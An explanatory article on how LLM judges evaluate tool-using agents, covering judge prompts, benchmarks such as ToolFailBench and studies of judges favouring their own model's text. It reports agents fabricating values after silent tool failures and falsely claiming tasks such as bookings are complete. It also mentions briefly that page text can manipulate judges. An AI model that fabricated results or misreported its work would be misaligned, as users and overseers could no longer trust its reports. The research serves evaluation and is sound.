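# Using an LLM to judge the response quality of tool-using agents

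## What an LLM judge of a tool-using agent does

A tool-using agent is a language model that calls software tools, such as a weather service or a company's order database, reads what they return and then answers a user. To find the best of several agents, or to check whether a new version is worse than the old one, developers have to score large numbers of these answers. Many of them give the job to a second, strong language model, called an LLM judge, with written instructions for grading. The judge may grade the same answer differently the next time, and even a perfectly consistent judge may be wrong.

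### One request from start to finish

Suppose a user types: "What will the weather be in Tokyo tomorrow, and how many yen will I get for 200 euros?" A model can't answer from its training data, because both facts are newer than the data. OpenAI's *Function calling*, a guide for developers, divides what happens next into five steps:

1. The developer's application sends the model the question and a list of tools it may call.
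2. The model responds with tool calls, each of which consists of a tool's name and some inputs. Here it calls a forecast tool with "Tokyo" and tomorrow's date, and a conversion tool with 200, "EUR" and "JPY".
3. The application runs the tools. (The model only requests them.)
4. The application sends the results back to the model: rain with a high of 11°C, and 36,000 yen. These figures are invented.
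5. The model writes an answer, or requests more tool calls if it needs them.

The agent might answer, "Expect rain in Tokyo tomorrow, with a high of 11°C. Your 200 euros comes to about 36,000 yen." This is the final response, the only text the user sees. The trace is the record of the tool calls, their inputs and the returned data. The response writer is the model that turns the trace into the final response. It is usually the agent's own model, but some evaluators use one fixed model to write the responses for every agent they compare.

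Some requests also require the agent to change something in the world. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* therefore separates the record of a run from its outcome, the state of the environment when the run ends. An agent can say that a flight is booked when the airline's database has no reservation.

### Why a model does the grading

The simplest grader would be a program that compares the final response with a stored correct answer, but it would reject correct free-text responses that are worded differently. "¥36,000, and take an umbrella, it'll be 11 degrees at most" is a good answer to the Tokyo question, yet it shares almost no wording with the stored one. Looser measures such as BLEU and ROUGE, which count the words and phrases that a text shares with a reference, can also penalize good answers for their wording, and they can score wrong answers highly. A response that gives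 the high as 17°C instead of 11°C shares nearly every word with the correct one. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, called both measures ineffective for open-ended questions.

A tool-use task may have no lasting correct answer to store, since tomorrow's forecast for Tokyo changes every day. It may also have no single correct sequence of tool calls. Qin, Liang and colleagues (2023) built a large set of tasks on more than 16,000 real web services for *ToolLLM*. They decided against fixing one correct sequence per task because the services change over time and a task can have unlimited valid solutions.

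Human raters can handle all of this, but they are slow and expensive. Zheng and colleagues needed 58 raters to collect about 3,000 votes on 80 questions, while *AgentJudgeBench* (Verma, Saha et al., 2026), a study of how reliably models judge tool calls, ran 321,648 evaluations. Raters also disagree with one another, which *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai et al., 2026) lists as a limit of human evaluation separate from its cost.

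Programs are still useful when there is one right answer. For example, a few lines of code can check whether a refund is in the database. Anthropic recommends combining such checks with model and human graders.

### What goes in and what comes out

You et al. write the ordinary LLM judge as a function, ŷ = J(x, C), where x is the thing under evaluation, C is whatever context the evaluator supplies (instructions, a scoring guide, perhaps a correct answer) and ŷ is the verdict. Apart from x and C, the judge has only what its model learned in training. If x is the final response about Tokyo and C is the user's question, the judge can't tell from its input whether the forecast was 11°C or 17°C.

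A judge can score a single response, for example from 1 to 10, or compare two responses and pick the better one or declare a tie. Zheng and colleagues describe the trade-off between these methods. The number of comparisons grows quickly, because n agents make n(n−1)/2 pairs, which is 45 for ten agents and 190 for twenty. Single scores avoid that growth, but they can miss small differences between two responses, and they are likely to shift more than comparisons do if the judge model changes.

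A judge can also pass or fail a piece of work instead of scoring it on a ten-point scale. In *Advancing Tool-Augmented Large Language Models* (2024), absolute pass rates depended heavily on which GPT version did the judging. This is one reason evaluators use one fixed model version, prompt and set of settings for a judge.

A judge can give any of these verdicts with or without a reference answer. Zheng and colleagues showed how much a reference can matter by having GPT-4 grade pairs of answers to ten mathematics questions, with each pair shown in both orders. GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer in 14 of the 20 cases. That number fell to 6 when the prompt told it to solve the problem itself before grading, and to 3 when the researchers had it solve the problem separately and put that solution in the grading prompt. The wrong answers had misled GPT-4 even on an elementary problem that it could solve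 when asked on its own.

For an agent, the reference may be a correct sequence of tool calls rather than a correct text. Verma and colleagues ran every judge both with and without a reference. They consider judging without one the common case in deployment and the harder one, because the judge has to work out the correct calls from the user's query and the tool descriptions.

### Three things a score may reflect

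A score for the Tokyo answer could reflect how well the agent used its tools, how faithfully the response reports what the tools returned, or how well the response is written. The three can come apart:

- The agent never calls the conversion tool, and the response admits that it didn't look up the yen amount. The tool use is poor, but the report of it is faithful and may be nicely written.
- The agent makes both calls correctly and the response gives the high as 17°C. Only the faithfulness has failed.
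- The agent makes both calls correctly and pastes the raw data into the response. Every figure is right, and most users would find it unpleasant to read.

Verma and colleagues divide tool use further, scoring four criteria: whether the agent picked the right tools, whether it gave them the right inputs, whether it made the calls in the right order, and whether the calls covered everything the user asked for. They stress that these failures don't reliably occur together, so a judge may be reliable on one criterion and miss failures on another.

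Some evaluators do assess the three separately. Anthropic sketches an evaluation of an agent that handles a customer's refund request. Code checks the tool calls and the state of the refund, while a model judge checks separately whether the response is based on the policy the agent looked up and whether it showed empathy. *CryptoAnalystBench* (Eswaran, Golev and colleagues, 2026) covers agents that write long market analyses from many tool results. It checks individual claims against their sources in one step and uses a judge to rate qualities such as relevance and depth in another. *ToolFailBench* (2026) labels particular faults instead of giving an overall quality score. Two of its four labels concern tool use (skipping a needed tool and using an unnecessary one), and two concern faithfulness (ignoring a result and inventing output).

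A single overall score doesn't show what an agent did wrong, because a bad tool call and a clumsy sentence can both lead to a 7 out of 10.

### How a fluent response hides a failed call

Tools fail, and how they fail matters. In the format that Anthropic's *Handle tool calls* prescribes, an application can mark a result as an error and attach a message, for example that the weather service is unavailable. The model should then tell the user that it couldn't get the weather. A nastier case is a tool that reports success and returns nothing usable. Say the conversion tool comes back with the status "ok" and an empty value. Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026), in *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, sort the possible responses into four kinds, which for the yen amount would look like this:

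- Honest report: "The currency service returned no value, so I can't give you the amount in yen."
- Hedged response: "It should be about 36,000 yen, but I couldn't confirm today's rate."
- Fabrication: "Your 200 euros comes to about 36,000 yen."
- Unfaithful refusal: "I'm not able to convert currencies." This is false, since the agent has a tool for exactly that.

The fabricated sentence matches the one from the successful run word for word, so a judge that reads only the final response has no basis for scoring the two differently, however capable it is.

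Sethi and colleagues measured how often this happens by forcing tool calls that returned useless data. They prompted their main test model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to base its answer on the value the tool returned. When the tool reported an error, the model never fabricated a value or gave a false reason for declining. When the tool reported success, the model did one or the other in 8.1% of cases with an empty result and 45.3% of cases with a blacked-out value. Gemini 2.5 Flash is a small model from 2025, so these percentages may not carry over to current agents. The gap between failures the tool reports and failures it doesn't is the more useful finding, because a judge is also least likely to notice the unreported ones.

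Faults in tool use can also be invisible in the reply. *trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026) gives the example of a support agent that refunds the correct amount without first running the required eligibility check. Its reply to the customer is identical to that of an agent that followed the rules. An agent can also promise the customer something that nothing in the trace supports. The promise appears in the reply, but a judge needs the trace to recognise it as invented.

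Agents that act on a user's behalf also report work they haven't done. In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, Advani (2026) examined 9,876 runs of simulated customer service. The agent ended by claiming the task was complete in 45% of failed airline runs and 47% of failed retail runs. The figure was 3% in telecom, where the simulated user could check the state of things independently. Advani also found that judges tended to treat a confident closing message as evidence that the work was done, even when they had the full record of the run.

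Still, the trace does help the judge check the agent's claims. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) describes a run in which an agent emailed a new employee and wrote that the staff handbook was attached. The judge could see that the tool call contained no attachment and marked the criterion as unmet. In another run, the agent said the flight booking was complete and entered both flights in the user's calendar as confirmed, although it had never verified the booking. The calendar entries also made the booking look successful, so only checking the booking itself would show whether it was.

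### The biases and where the method came from

Even a judge given the whole trace may base its score on the wrong features of a response. A judge with self-preference scores text from its own model or model family higher than the text's quality warrants. One with verbosity bias scores longer text higher even when the extra length adds nothing of value. Style bias makes the score change with tone, format or phrasing when the content is the same. In comparisons, position bias makes the judge favour a response because it appears first or second. Any of these biases can lead a judge to give different scores to two agents that made identical tool calls.

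Three of the four appear in a 2023 study by Zheng and colleagues, who called self-preference "self-enhancement bias". They tested whether a strong model could replace human raters in judging chatbots. They wrote MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-turn questions in eight categories, from writing to mathematics, and collected answers from six models. GPT-4 and 58 human raters, mostly graduate students, then compared the answers in pairs. GPT-4 agreed with a human rater in 85% of cases, compared with 81% agreement between two humans.

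Those well-known figures exclude ties and cases where GPT-4 changed its verdict when the answers swapped places. When these are included, agreement falls to 66% between GPT-4 and a human and 63% between two humans (random choice would give 33%). GPT-4 still does about as well as a second human, but that is a much lower standard than the earlier figures suggest. Agreement also depended on the gap in quality between the two models, ranging from about 70% for closely matched models to nearly 100% for very unequal ones. A judge may therefore be less reliable for separating the top few agents on a leaderboard.

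The same study tested the biases on a small scale. To measure position bias, the researchers had each judge compare two similar answers in both orders. GPT-4 gave consistent verdicts 65% of the time, and Claude-v1, an early Anthropic model, did so only 23.8% of the time. Their remedy was to judge every pair in both orders and count a win only if it held both times. To measure verbosity bias, they took 23 answers that contained lists and added a reworded copy of the list to each. Claude-v1 and GPT-3.5 preferred the padded version 91.3% of the time, while GPT-4 preferred it 8.7% of the time. They reached no conclusion on self-preference. GPT-4 gave its own answers a win rate 10% higher than humans did, and Claude-v1 gave its own 25% more, but both also favoured some other models, and GPT-3.5 didn't favour itself.

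Within weeks, Qin and colleagues applied LLM judging to tool use with ToolEval, the automatic evaluator they built for ToolLLM. It used ChatGPT as the judge to measure a pass rate and a win rate. The pass rate is the share of tasks an agent completes within a limited budget, and the win rate is how often the judge prefers one agent's solution to another's. The judge voted at least four times on each verdict, and the majority decided. Qin and colleagues reported that the verdicts agreed with human annotators 87.1% of the time on passes and 80.3% on preferences.

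ToolEval's rules already accounted for some of the problems with failed calls. An agent that tried every tool, got nothing useful and admitted it would pass. If the available tools couldn't solve the task, an agent that invented an answer and announced the task complete would fail. The win rate was based on both the final answer and the tool calls. Its criteria included how rich the answer was, how accurately it described what the agent had done, how many tools the agent tried (more was better) and how many calls were redundant (fewer was better). Human experts disagreed on a similar point. Some preferred a quick solution with few calls, while others preferred one that checked its facts against several services.

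## What published benchmarks show their judges and ask of them

ToolEval put its criteria in a prompt to ChatGPT. Later evaluators have used quite different prompts for much the same job, and many papers print theirs in an appendix. A judge prompt can have about nine parts. Six give the judge material to work with: a role, the user's question, descriptions of the tools, the trace, the final response, and perhaps a reference answer or policy document. The other three tell it how to respond: a scoring scale, a request for reasons and an output format. Few prompts have all nine, and missing material limits what the judge can notice.

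Four examples differ on almost every part:

- Fawzi, Swamy and colleagues (2025), in *SCRIBE*, trained small models to answer students' questions about feedback reports from online courses. The models could call six tools, including a grade calculator and a textbook search. GPT-4.1 was the judge.
- *ToolFailBench* uses two judges, one from the Qwen model family and one from the GLM family, to label how a model went wrong with its tools.
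- Laskar, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *From Text to Voice*, tested whether voice agents make the right tool calls from spoken requests. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were the main judges.
- Jia, Kamboj and colleagues (2026), in *Nomad*, built a system that explores a document collection without waiting for a question. An "explorer" agent looks for interesting findings, and a "verifier" agent scores each one before it can go into a report. The verifier is part of the system rather than of a benchmark, but it does a judge's work.

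| | Fawzi and colleagues | *ToolFailBench* | Laskar and colleagues | Jia and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question | Student's question and feedback report | User's question and type of task | Conversation so far | None |
| Tools | Descriptions of all tools | The expected call | List of all tools | The judge has its own |
| Trace | Reasoning, calls and results | Calls and results | No results, since the test stops at the call | Withheld |
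| Text judged | Final response | Final response | Tool call or reply | Finding, without citations |
| Reference | None | Expected call and required values | None in the printed prompt | None |
| Verdict | Yes or no on five criteria | One label and up to three scores | 1 or 0 | True or false per claim, then averaged |
| Reasons | Before the verdict | In one field of the output | Not allowed | For each claim |

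### The role, the question and the tools

The opening line of a judge prompt usually assigns the model a role. Fawzi and colleagues call it an impartial judge, and ToolFailBench calls it an expert evaluator. Neither paper compares verdicts with and without such a line, so its effect is unknown.

ToolFailBench explains in its judges' prompt that the tools return values chosen to differ from what a model probably learned in training. The prompt gives the example of a stock price that comes back as $247.83 when the training data suggests about $180. A judge model may well have learned the $180 price too, and without the explanation it could mark an answer that faithfully reports the tool's value as an error.

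A judge that sees the list of available tools can consider what the agent could have done instead. One of SCRIBE's criteria fails an agent that passed over a clearly better tool, which a judge can't assess from the calls alone. Laskar and colleagues pass an agent that makes no call when no tool fits, which also requires the list. ToolFailBench names the one expected call. This makes judging easier, but one of its judges is instructed to label every run without that tool as a skipped call, even if the agent got the same fact from another suitable tool. This could happen because agents in each of the benchmark's domains have nine tools to choose from.

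### The trace

A judge that reads only the final response also can't tell a retrieved fact from a remembered one. Two models that *ToolFailBench* kept off its main leaderboard, glm-4-9b and mistral-7b, made no clean tool calls on the tasks that required one, yet several of their answers named a tool as the source and gave plausible values. The software that reads mistral-7b's calls may be partly responsible for its lack of clean ones. The judges' instructions treat only the separate list of executed calls as evidence, so text in the answer that looks like a tool call doesn't count.

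The inputs to a tool call can matter as much as the results. The rubric in *SCRIBE* describes a response that discusses weeks 4 and 5 of a course when the agent asked the tool only about week 4. The part about week 5 has no basis, and a judge can see that most quickly from the input.

Fawzi and colleagues also show the judge the agent's written reasoning. This explains why the agent chose a tool, but it also gives the judge more of the confident prose that swayed judges in Advani's study. Jia and colleagues instead withhold the explorer's reasoning and tool calls from their verifier, and strip the citations from each finding so that the tags can't influence the score. The verifier has to find the support itself. It can confirm that a claim is true, but not whether the explorer looked it up or remembered it. This design works for checking that a report is trustworthy, but it is not much use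 for comparing how well agents use tools.

The voice study ends each test once the agent has proposed a tool call or replied in words, so its scores measure the decision to call a tool but not how faithfully the agent reports the results.

Long traces may not fit in the prompt. You et al. describe judges of long computer sessions that filter the recent history and summarize older steps. Leaving out steps can make a judge too harsh or too lenient. For example, a support agent may have to check a customer's eligibility before issuing a refund. If the shortened trace omits that check, the judge may fail an agent that followed the rules. The judge may also pass an agent that broke them if the trace omits an early mistake, such as a refund to the wrong account. The prompt should at least state where steps are missing.

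### References and policy documents

A reference answer changes what a judge counts as a mistake. In one case from Laskar and colleagues, a user asked about the capital of Jamaica and the agent correctly replied with a description of Kingston. The reference was a search call with the query "capital of Jamaica". Both judges, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5, failed the reply when they saw the reference and passed it when they didn't. In another case, a user wanted a hotel in Portland and the agent asked for dates and preferences, while the reference was to search immediately. Without the reference, Gemini 2.5 Pro passed the reply and GPT-5 failed it.

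All three voice models in this comparison scored higher when the judges had no reference. Laskar and colleagues suggest that a visible reference may lead judges to penalize small deviations in responses that work well, which fits the hotel case. The Kingston case is less clear. The reply is helpful, but an evaluator who wants facts from an approved source has good reason to fail it, and the judge can apply that standard only if the prompt states it.

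References can also make a judge too lenient. For ToolFailBench tasks that need no tool, the judges check only whether the answer contains certain required values. Their instructions tell them to ignore factual errors on related points the user didn't ask about. An answer with the right keyword and a wrong explanation may therefore pass.

None of the four prompts includes a policy document, although SCRIBE's includes a feedback report, which similarly gives the judge a text to check claims against. A judge needs the policy when it evaluates a customer-service agent. If it has the full trace of the refund but not the eligibility rule, it has no basis for penalizing the agent for skipping the eligibility check.

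### Scores, labels and single claims

Fawzi and colleagues ask the judge for a yes or no on five criteria: relevance, actionability, tool relevance, correctness, and spelling and grammar. Each criterion gets a separate prompt, with instructions to ignore the others, so that one fault doesn't affect every score. When judging relevance, for example, the judge must disregard inaccurate statements, since correctness covers them.

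The judge has to pass every response to a purely informational question on actionability, regardless of what the response says, so the pass rate depends partly on the mix of questions. Every model got a perfect score for spelling and grammar, so those scores don't help compare the models.

The voice study's prompt tells the judge to return a single digit, which is 1 if the agent picked the right tool or rightly made no call. Neither criterion covers the inputs to the call, so an agent that picks the right flight-search tool but enters a misheard city seems to meet them. That is a serious gap for a study of speech. Laskar and colleagues separately examined requests that a model handled correctly as text but wrongly as audio. Wrong input values were the largest group of errors, at 57.2% for Gemini 3.1 Flash Live, 54.3% for GPT-Realtime-1.5 and 39.5% for Qwen3-Omni. A judge might fail a misheard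 city anyway, because the prompt opens with the question of whether the response is accurate, but the digit alone doesn't show which reading the judge applied.

ToolFailBench asks for a label. The Qwen judge works through a decision tree for tasks that need a tool:

1. Did the agent call the expected tool? If not, the label is a skipped tool.
2. Does the answer contain specific data, such as a date or a percentage, that the tool didn't return? If so, the label is fabrication.
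3. Does the answer faithfully reflect the returned values? If not, the label is an ignored result. Otherwise the work is correct.

The order of the steps matters because the judge stops at the first match. Suppose the tool returns $247.83 and the agent answers $180 from memory. This clearly fits the rubric's definition of an ignored result. But $180 is also a specific figure that the tool didn't return, so a judge that takes step 2 literally will label it fabrication and never reach step 3. This doesn't change the overall failure rate, but the split between the two labels may partly depend on how literally the judge reads step 2.

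The shared rubric also lists differences that judges should tolerate, such as "$1,001" for "1001" or "5h 47m" for "347 minutes". The benchmark's rule-based checker is stricter about such differences.

Jia and colleagues use smaller units still. Their verifier splits a finding into separate claims, marks each one true or false, and averages the marks. They say they do this to remove "ambiguity and subjectiveness" from the scoring. A judge asked for one overall score has to decide how many points to deduct for an unsupported figure, and it may decide differently each time. Checking whether a source gives a particular figure is a narrower task. The explorer can also use the claim-by-claim results to see what to fix, since a finding that scores too low goes back to it with the verifier's comments.

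One weakness of averaging is that it gives a minor detail as much weight as the main conclusion. In one run, the explorer argued that hiring more health and care workers would create jobs, help women and young people, and soften the effects of automation. The verifier rechecked five factual points, including a predicted shortfall of 11 million health workers by 2030, and gave the finding 8 out of 10. It couldn't confirm that the hiring would protect labour's share of national income, which was a large part of what made the idea interesting, but the finding passed with that caveat.

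### Reasons and output format

In SCRIBE, GPT-4.1 must restate the question, summarize the response, summarize the tool inputs and reason through the criterion before it answers yes or no. A person who doubts a verdict can check these steps for a mistake. The single digit in the voice study takes few tokens and is easy for a program to read, but it comes with no written reasoning to check. Some models reason internally before they answer, so a one-digit output doesn't mean the judge did no reasoning.

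ToolFailBench keeps most of the judges' reasoning out of their output. The Qwen judge must not show its path through the decision tree. The GLM judge gets the shared rubric plus its own instructions. It first gathers evidence under five headings, such as the calls the agent made and the values in the answer that the tool didn't return. It then chooses a label and must cite at least one piece of evidence in its output. A citation is easy to check against the trace, but it doesn't prove that the judge based its verdict on that evidence.

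Both judges return their verdicts in JSON. Occasionally a judge returned no label, and ToolFailBench left those cases out of the totals. There were few of them, but an evaluator should report the number. If judges fail more often on long or messy traces, leaving those cases out will make the agents that produce such traces look better than they are.

### Judges that gather their own evidence

Nomad's verifier is the only one of these judges that can look anything up. You et al. describe two kinds of evidence that the others may lack: the state of the world after the agent's run, and facts that are in neither the prompt nor the judge model's training data.

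*Agent-as-a-Judge* (Zhuge et al., 2024) introduced the idea of using an agent to judge other agents. Zhuge and colleagues wrote DevAI, a set of 55 programming tasks in which an agent has to develop AI software, and had three human experts assess several agents' work. They then compared an ordinary LLM judge with a judge agent on the same work. The judge agent examines what the developer agent produced along the way. It scores each requirement of a task as well as the whole, according to *When AIs Judge AIs* (2025).

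A later review, *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025), reports 365 requirements and about 90% agreement between the judge agent and the human assessment, compared with a typical 60–70% for ordinary LLM judging. The judge agent took about two hours and cost $30.58, while the humans took 86.5 hours and cost $1,297.50. These savings are relative to human experts, so they don't show that a judge agent is cheaper than an LLM judge that reads each case once.

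Programming also suits this method unusually well, because a judge can open a file or run a test. *A Comprehensive Survey of Self-Evolving AI Agents* (2025) lists added complexity and uncertain transfer to other fields as the method's main difficulties. Some of that complexity may not be useful, since You et al. report that the original system's memory seems to have helped little and may have carried errors forward.

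You et al. also give a formal definition, which replaces the single function J(x, C) with a loop:

aₜ ~ π(· | sₜ), oₜ = Ω(aₜ), sₜ₊₁ = u(sₜ, aₜ, oₜ), ŷ = g(s_T)

Here sₜ is what the judge has gathered by step t, starting with the work it is evaluating. The policy π picks the next check aₜ, the check returns an observation oₜ, and u adds that observation to what the judge already has. After the last step, T, the function g turns everything gathered into a verdict. For the Tokyo answer, the first check might be a call to the conversion service, which returns 36,000 yen, and the second a call for the forecast. At least one check has to find evidence, test something specific or reassess an earlier judgment using another finding. Asking several models for the same overall score and counting votes doesn't meet this requirement.

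Some of these judges follow fixed rules about which tool to use, while others call a tool only when their evidence looks thin or use one result to choose the next check. The most active judges create new evidence. In *Online Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026), the judge enters a simulated world and interacts with the agent under test through the same dialogue and actions as any other character. It plans a situation that should bring out the behaviour it is testing, watches what happens, and tries a different approach if the evidence is inconclusive.

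Such a judge also needs a rule for what happens when time runs out. In Online Agent-as-a-Judge, a separate step then gives a verdict based on the evidence available. Nomad's verifier gives an unresolved claim a zero, the same as a false one. That is a sensible default for keeping errors out of a report, but it would penalize claims that are merely hard to check if used as a score for comparing agents.

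Agentic judges have shown uneven benefits so far. You et al. compared five of them with three ordinary judges trained to reason before answering. On RM-Bench, which tests whether a judge can spot subtle errors despite differences in style, the best agentic judge scored 83.7% and the other four between 50.2% and 66.9%. The ordinary judges scored 70.4% to 73.9%. On JudgeBench, where one of two responses is objectively correct, the best agentic judge scored 66.7% and the best ordinary one 67.7%. The judges ran on different underlying models, so the gaps can't be attributed to evidence gathering alone. Both benchmarks also consist of fixed pairs of responses, with no database to inspect after an agent's run, so the scores are little evidence of how agentic judges perform in the situation they are meant for.

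The extra checks take time and money, and each is another chance for error. A judge may test the wrong claim, retrieve weak evidence or misread a result, and then give a wrong verdict that looks well supported. Web pages and files can contain text designed to manipulate the judge. A judge that repeats the agent's steps may get a different Tokyo forecast three hours later and fail an accurate answer, or it may refund a customer twice. A safer approach is to give the judge the original tool results, along with either read-only access or an isolated copy of the environment.

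### What a printed prompt can show

Printed prompts are good evidence of what evaluators ask for, but they can be incomplete or contradict the rest of the paper. The template in *SCRIBE* has a slot for the tool descriptions but none for the question, the feedback report or the trace, although Fawzi and colleagues write that GPT-4.1 received all of them. Their rubric for human raters also penalizes misuse of a tool only if it makes the final answer wrong, while their prompt tells the judge to fail any response that involved a wrong input. The voice study's appendix prints a prompt for rewriting users' questions under the title of the judge prompt. Repeating an evaluation requires the exact text sent to the judge, filled in for at least one real case, along with the model version and settings.

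Even a complete prompt doesn't show how often the judge's verdicts are right. To test whether a rubric, a reference or a request for reasons improves accuracy, researchers need cases with known answers, which Verma and colleagues used. The two judges in *ToolFailBench* applied the same definitions to the same traces, but the average rate of clean tool use was about six percentage points lower under the Qwen judge than under the GLM judge. Where they disagreed on a label, at least one of them was wrong, and the prompts don't show which. Each judge also had its own extra instructions, so the gap could come from the models or from the wording.

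## Experiments on whether judges favour their own model's text

Two judges can score the same agent differently because one of them is grading text from its own model. In 2023, Zheng and colleagues tested whether judges favour such text but couldn't determine whether they do. Later researchers have tested many more models and still disagree about the size of the effect, mostly because they measure it in different ways.

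### Separating bias from quality

A judge may score its own model's text higher because the text is better. In 2023 GPT-4 wrote better answers than nearly every other model, so an unbiased GPT-4 judge should have preferred its own answers most of the time. Recent work also has trouble separating bias from quality. In *Structural Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, Piaget, Rosselet and Gaspoz (2026) had four models judge 8,000 blind comparisons of word definitions, some from published dictionaries and some written by the same four models. They report a self-preference of up to 73.3 percentage points, which would be much less alarming if that model wrote the best definitions than if all the definitions were equally good.

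Researchers therefore need a measure of quality that doesn't come from the judge, such as human ratings or a known correct answer. Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, show why with a simulated judge. It scores each text at 0.8 times its true quality and adds 0.25 if the text is its own. Here is that rule applied to three invented pairs:

| Quality of own text | Quality of other text | Judge's scores (own, other) | Raw gap | Deserved part | Undeserved part |
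|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.81, 0.40 | 0.41 | 0.16 | 0.25 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.65, 0.40 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.49, 0.56 | −0.07 | −0.32 | 0.25 |

The bias is the same in every row, but the raw gap overstates it in the first row and hides it in the last. A judge that ranks its own text below a competitor's can still inflate the score it gives that text.

### Early explanations: recognition and familiarity

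*LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) tests whether models prefer their own text because they recognize it. GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 summarized news articles. Each model then compared its own summaries with ones by the other models or by humans, picking the better summary in one test and the one it had written in another. GPT-4 identified its own summaries 73.5% of the time. After training on 500 examples, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 identified theirs more than 90% of the time, and the better a model became at recognizing its summaries, the more strongly it preferred them.

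In another test, the researchers swapped the labels so that the prompt credited the judge with the other model's summary. On one of the two sets of articles, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 switched to preferring the summary labelled as their own. On the other set, the swap made no clear difference. Ordinary judge prompts don't name the author, so this test shows that stated authorship can sway a judge but not that it usually does.

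The study had no independent ratings of the summaries, which Panickssery and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation. But when two models judged the same pairs, the rates at which they preferred their own summaries added up to more than 100%. So for some articles, each model preferred its own summary, and they can't both have been right. This indirectly shows that some of the preference was undeserved, but not how much.

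Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, used human votes as the measure of quality. Their data came from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two models. They calculated how often a judge agreed with the voters when the voters preferred the judge's own answer, and subtracted how often it agreed when they preferred the other one:

Bias = P(judge picks own | humans picked own) − P(judge picks other | humans picked other)

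GPT-4 agreed with people in 1,852 of the 1,960 cases where they preferred its answer (94.5%), but in only 118 of the 278 where they didn't (42.5%). This difference of 0.520 was the largest among the eight models tested. Three models had negative differences, meaning they underrated their own answers.

The 0.520 is probably too high as an estimate of favouritism. GPT-4 won 88% of the human votes, so many of its 278 losses may have been close calls, where even an unbiased judge would often disagree with the voter. In one of them, a user asked for a list of blue items. GPT-4 first explained that it couldn't see physical objects, while GPT-3.5 went straight to the list, and the voter preferred GPT-3.5.

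Wataoka and colleagues also proposed a simpler explanation than recognition, which is that judges favour text with low perplexity, meaning text that is predictable to them. A language model assigns a probability to each successive token (a word or part of a word). Perplexity is 1 divided by the geometric mean of these probabilities, so if a model typically gives the next token a probability of 1/4, the text's perplexity is 4. A model's own text tends to have low perplexity for it because it writes by choosing tokens to which it assigns high probability.

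Most of the judges favoured low-perplexity text more strongly than the human voters did. Most also treated their own answers much like other answers when the difference in perplexity was the same. The bias may therefore be a preference for familiar text. If so, hiding which model wrote an answer wouldn't help, and a judge would also favour text from other models with a similar style. The evidence comes from open models, because Wataoka and colleagues couldn't get perplexity values for GPT-4 or GPT-3.5.

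### Adjusting for quality with human ratings

Spiliopoulou and colleagues collected new data for *Play Favorites*. Nine models answered 596 prompts, which gave 5,364 answers. Three trained raters scored each answer on six qualities, including completeness and conciseness, and the nine models scored the same answers as judges. The researchers then fitted this equation to the judges' scores:

S̃ = α + δⱼ + βⱼS + γⱼ·[own text] + λ·[same family] + η + ε

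S̃ is the score from judge j, and S is the average human score for the same answer. δⱼ measures how lenient the judge's scores are for all models, and βⱼ measures how closely they follow the human scores. γⱼ is the self-preference, which applies only when the judge scores its own model's text. The family term λ applies when it scores text from other models in the same family. η adjusts for which of the six qualities the judge is scoring, α is a constant, and ε is the remaining error.

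The GPT judges and Claude 3.5 Sonnet favoured their own answers after this adjustment. Claude 2 and Claude 3 Sonnet showed almost no bias, and Llama 3 8B marked down its own answers, especially on faithfulness. GPT and Claude judges also favoured other models from their own families, while Llama and Mistral judges didn't.

These effects are small, but so are the differences between the models, whose average scores mostly fell between 0.90 and 1.0. Spiliopoulou and colleagues note that a difference of 0.02 between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o would be about as large as the self-preference they measured. A bias of that size could change which of the two ranks first, though it would hardly matter when comparing a strong model with a weak one.

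The adjustment depends on the accuracy of the human scores. The raters' agreement averaged 0.28, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. All three gave the same score 81% of the time, but most answers got high marks, so chance could explain much of that agreement. If noisy ratings miss part of a real difference in quality, the missing part appears as bias in the equation. Spiliopoulou and colleagues also replaced the human scores with scores from judges outside the model family being tested and got similar results. That makes rater noise a less likely explanation, although those judges may share blind spots.

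### Comparing answers of equal quality

Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, tried to hold quality constant by pairing answers with similar scores. Twenty models answered 100 questions, and GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored every answer out of 10. The researchers treated two answers as equally good if their average scores differed by no more than 0.25. Each of the 20 models then judged such pairs in both orders.

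The study measured how often each model chose its own answer in both orders, then subtracted a baseline, which was how often it chose a designated answer in both orders when neither answer was its own. The resulting bias was highest for LongCat-Flash-Chat, from the Chinese company Meituan, at 0.307 (74.1% minus 43.4%), and lowest for Claude Sonnet 4.5, at −0.229 (19.3% minus 42.2%). Eight models favoured themselves, nine favoured others and three were close to neutral.

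Models that could reliably pick the better answer were still often biased for or against their own text. The researchers also gave each model pairs of answers with an obvious winner, where the scores were at least 2.5 points apart. Thirteen models picked the better answer at least 80% of the time. Of those 13, six had a self-preference above 0.08, four were below −0.08 and three were in between. Newer versions weren't reliably fairer either. DeepSeek-V3-0324 had a self-preference of 0.024, while the later DeepSeek-V3.2 had one of 0.226. An evaluator who switches to a new version of a judge therefore can't assume that the old measurement still applies.

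This design relies on noisy scores. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro differed by 0.54 points on average when they scored the same answer, more than twice the margin for calling two answers equal. Averaging the two scores reduces the noise but doesn't remove it. In a check on deliberately difficult cases, human experts agreed with the equal-or-unequal labels 79.8% of the time.

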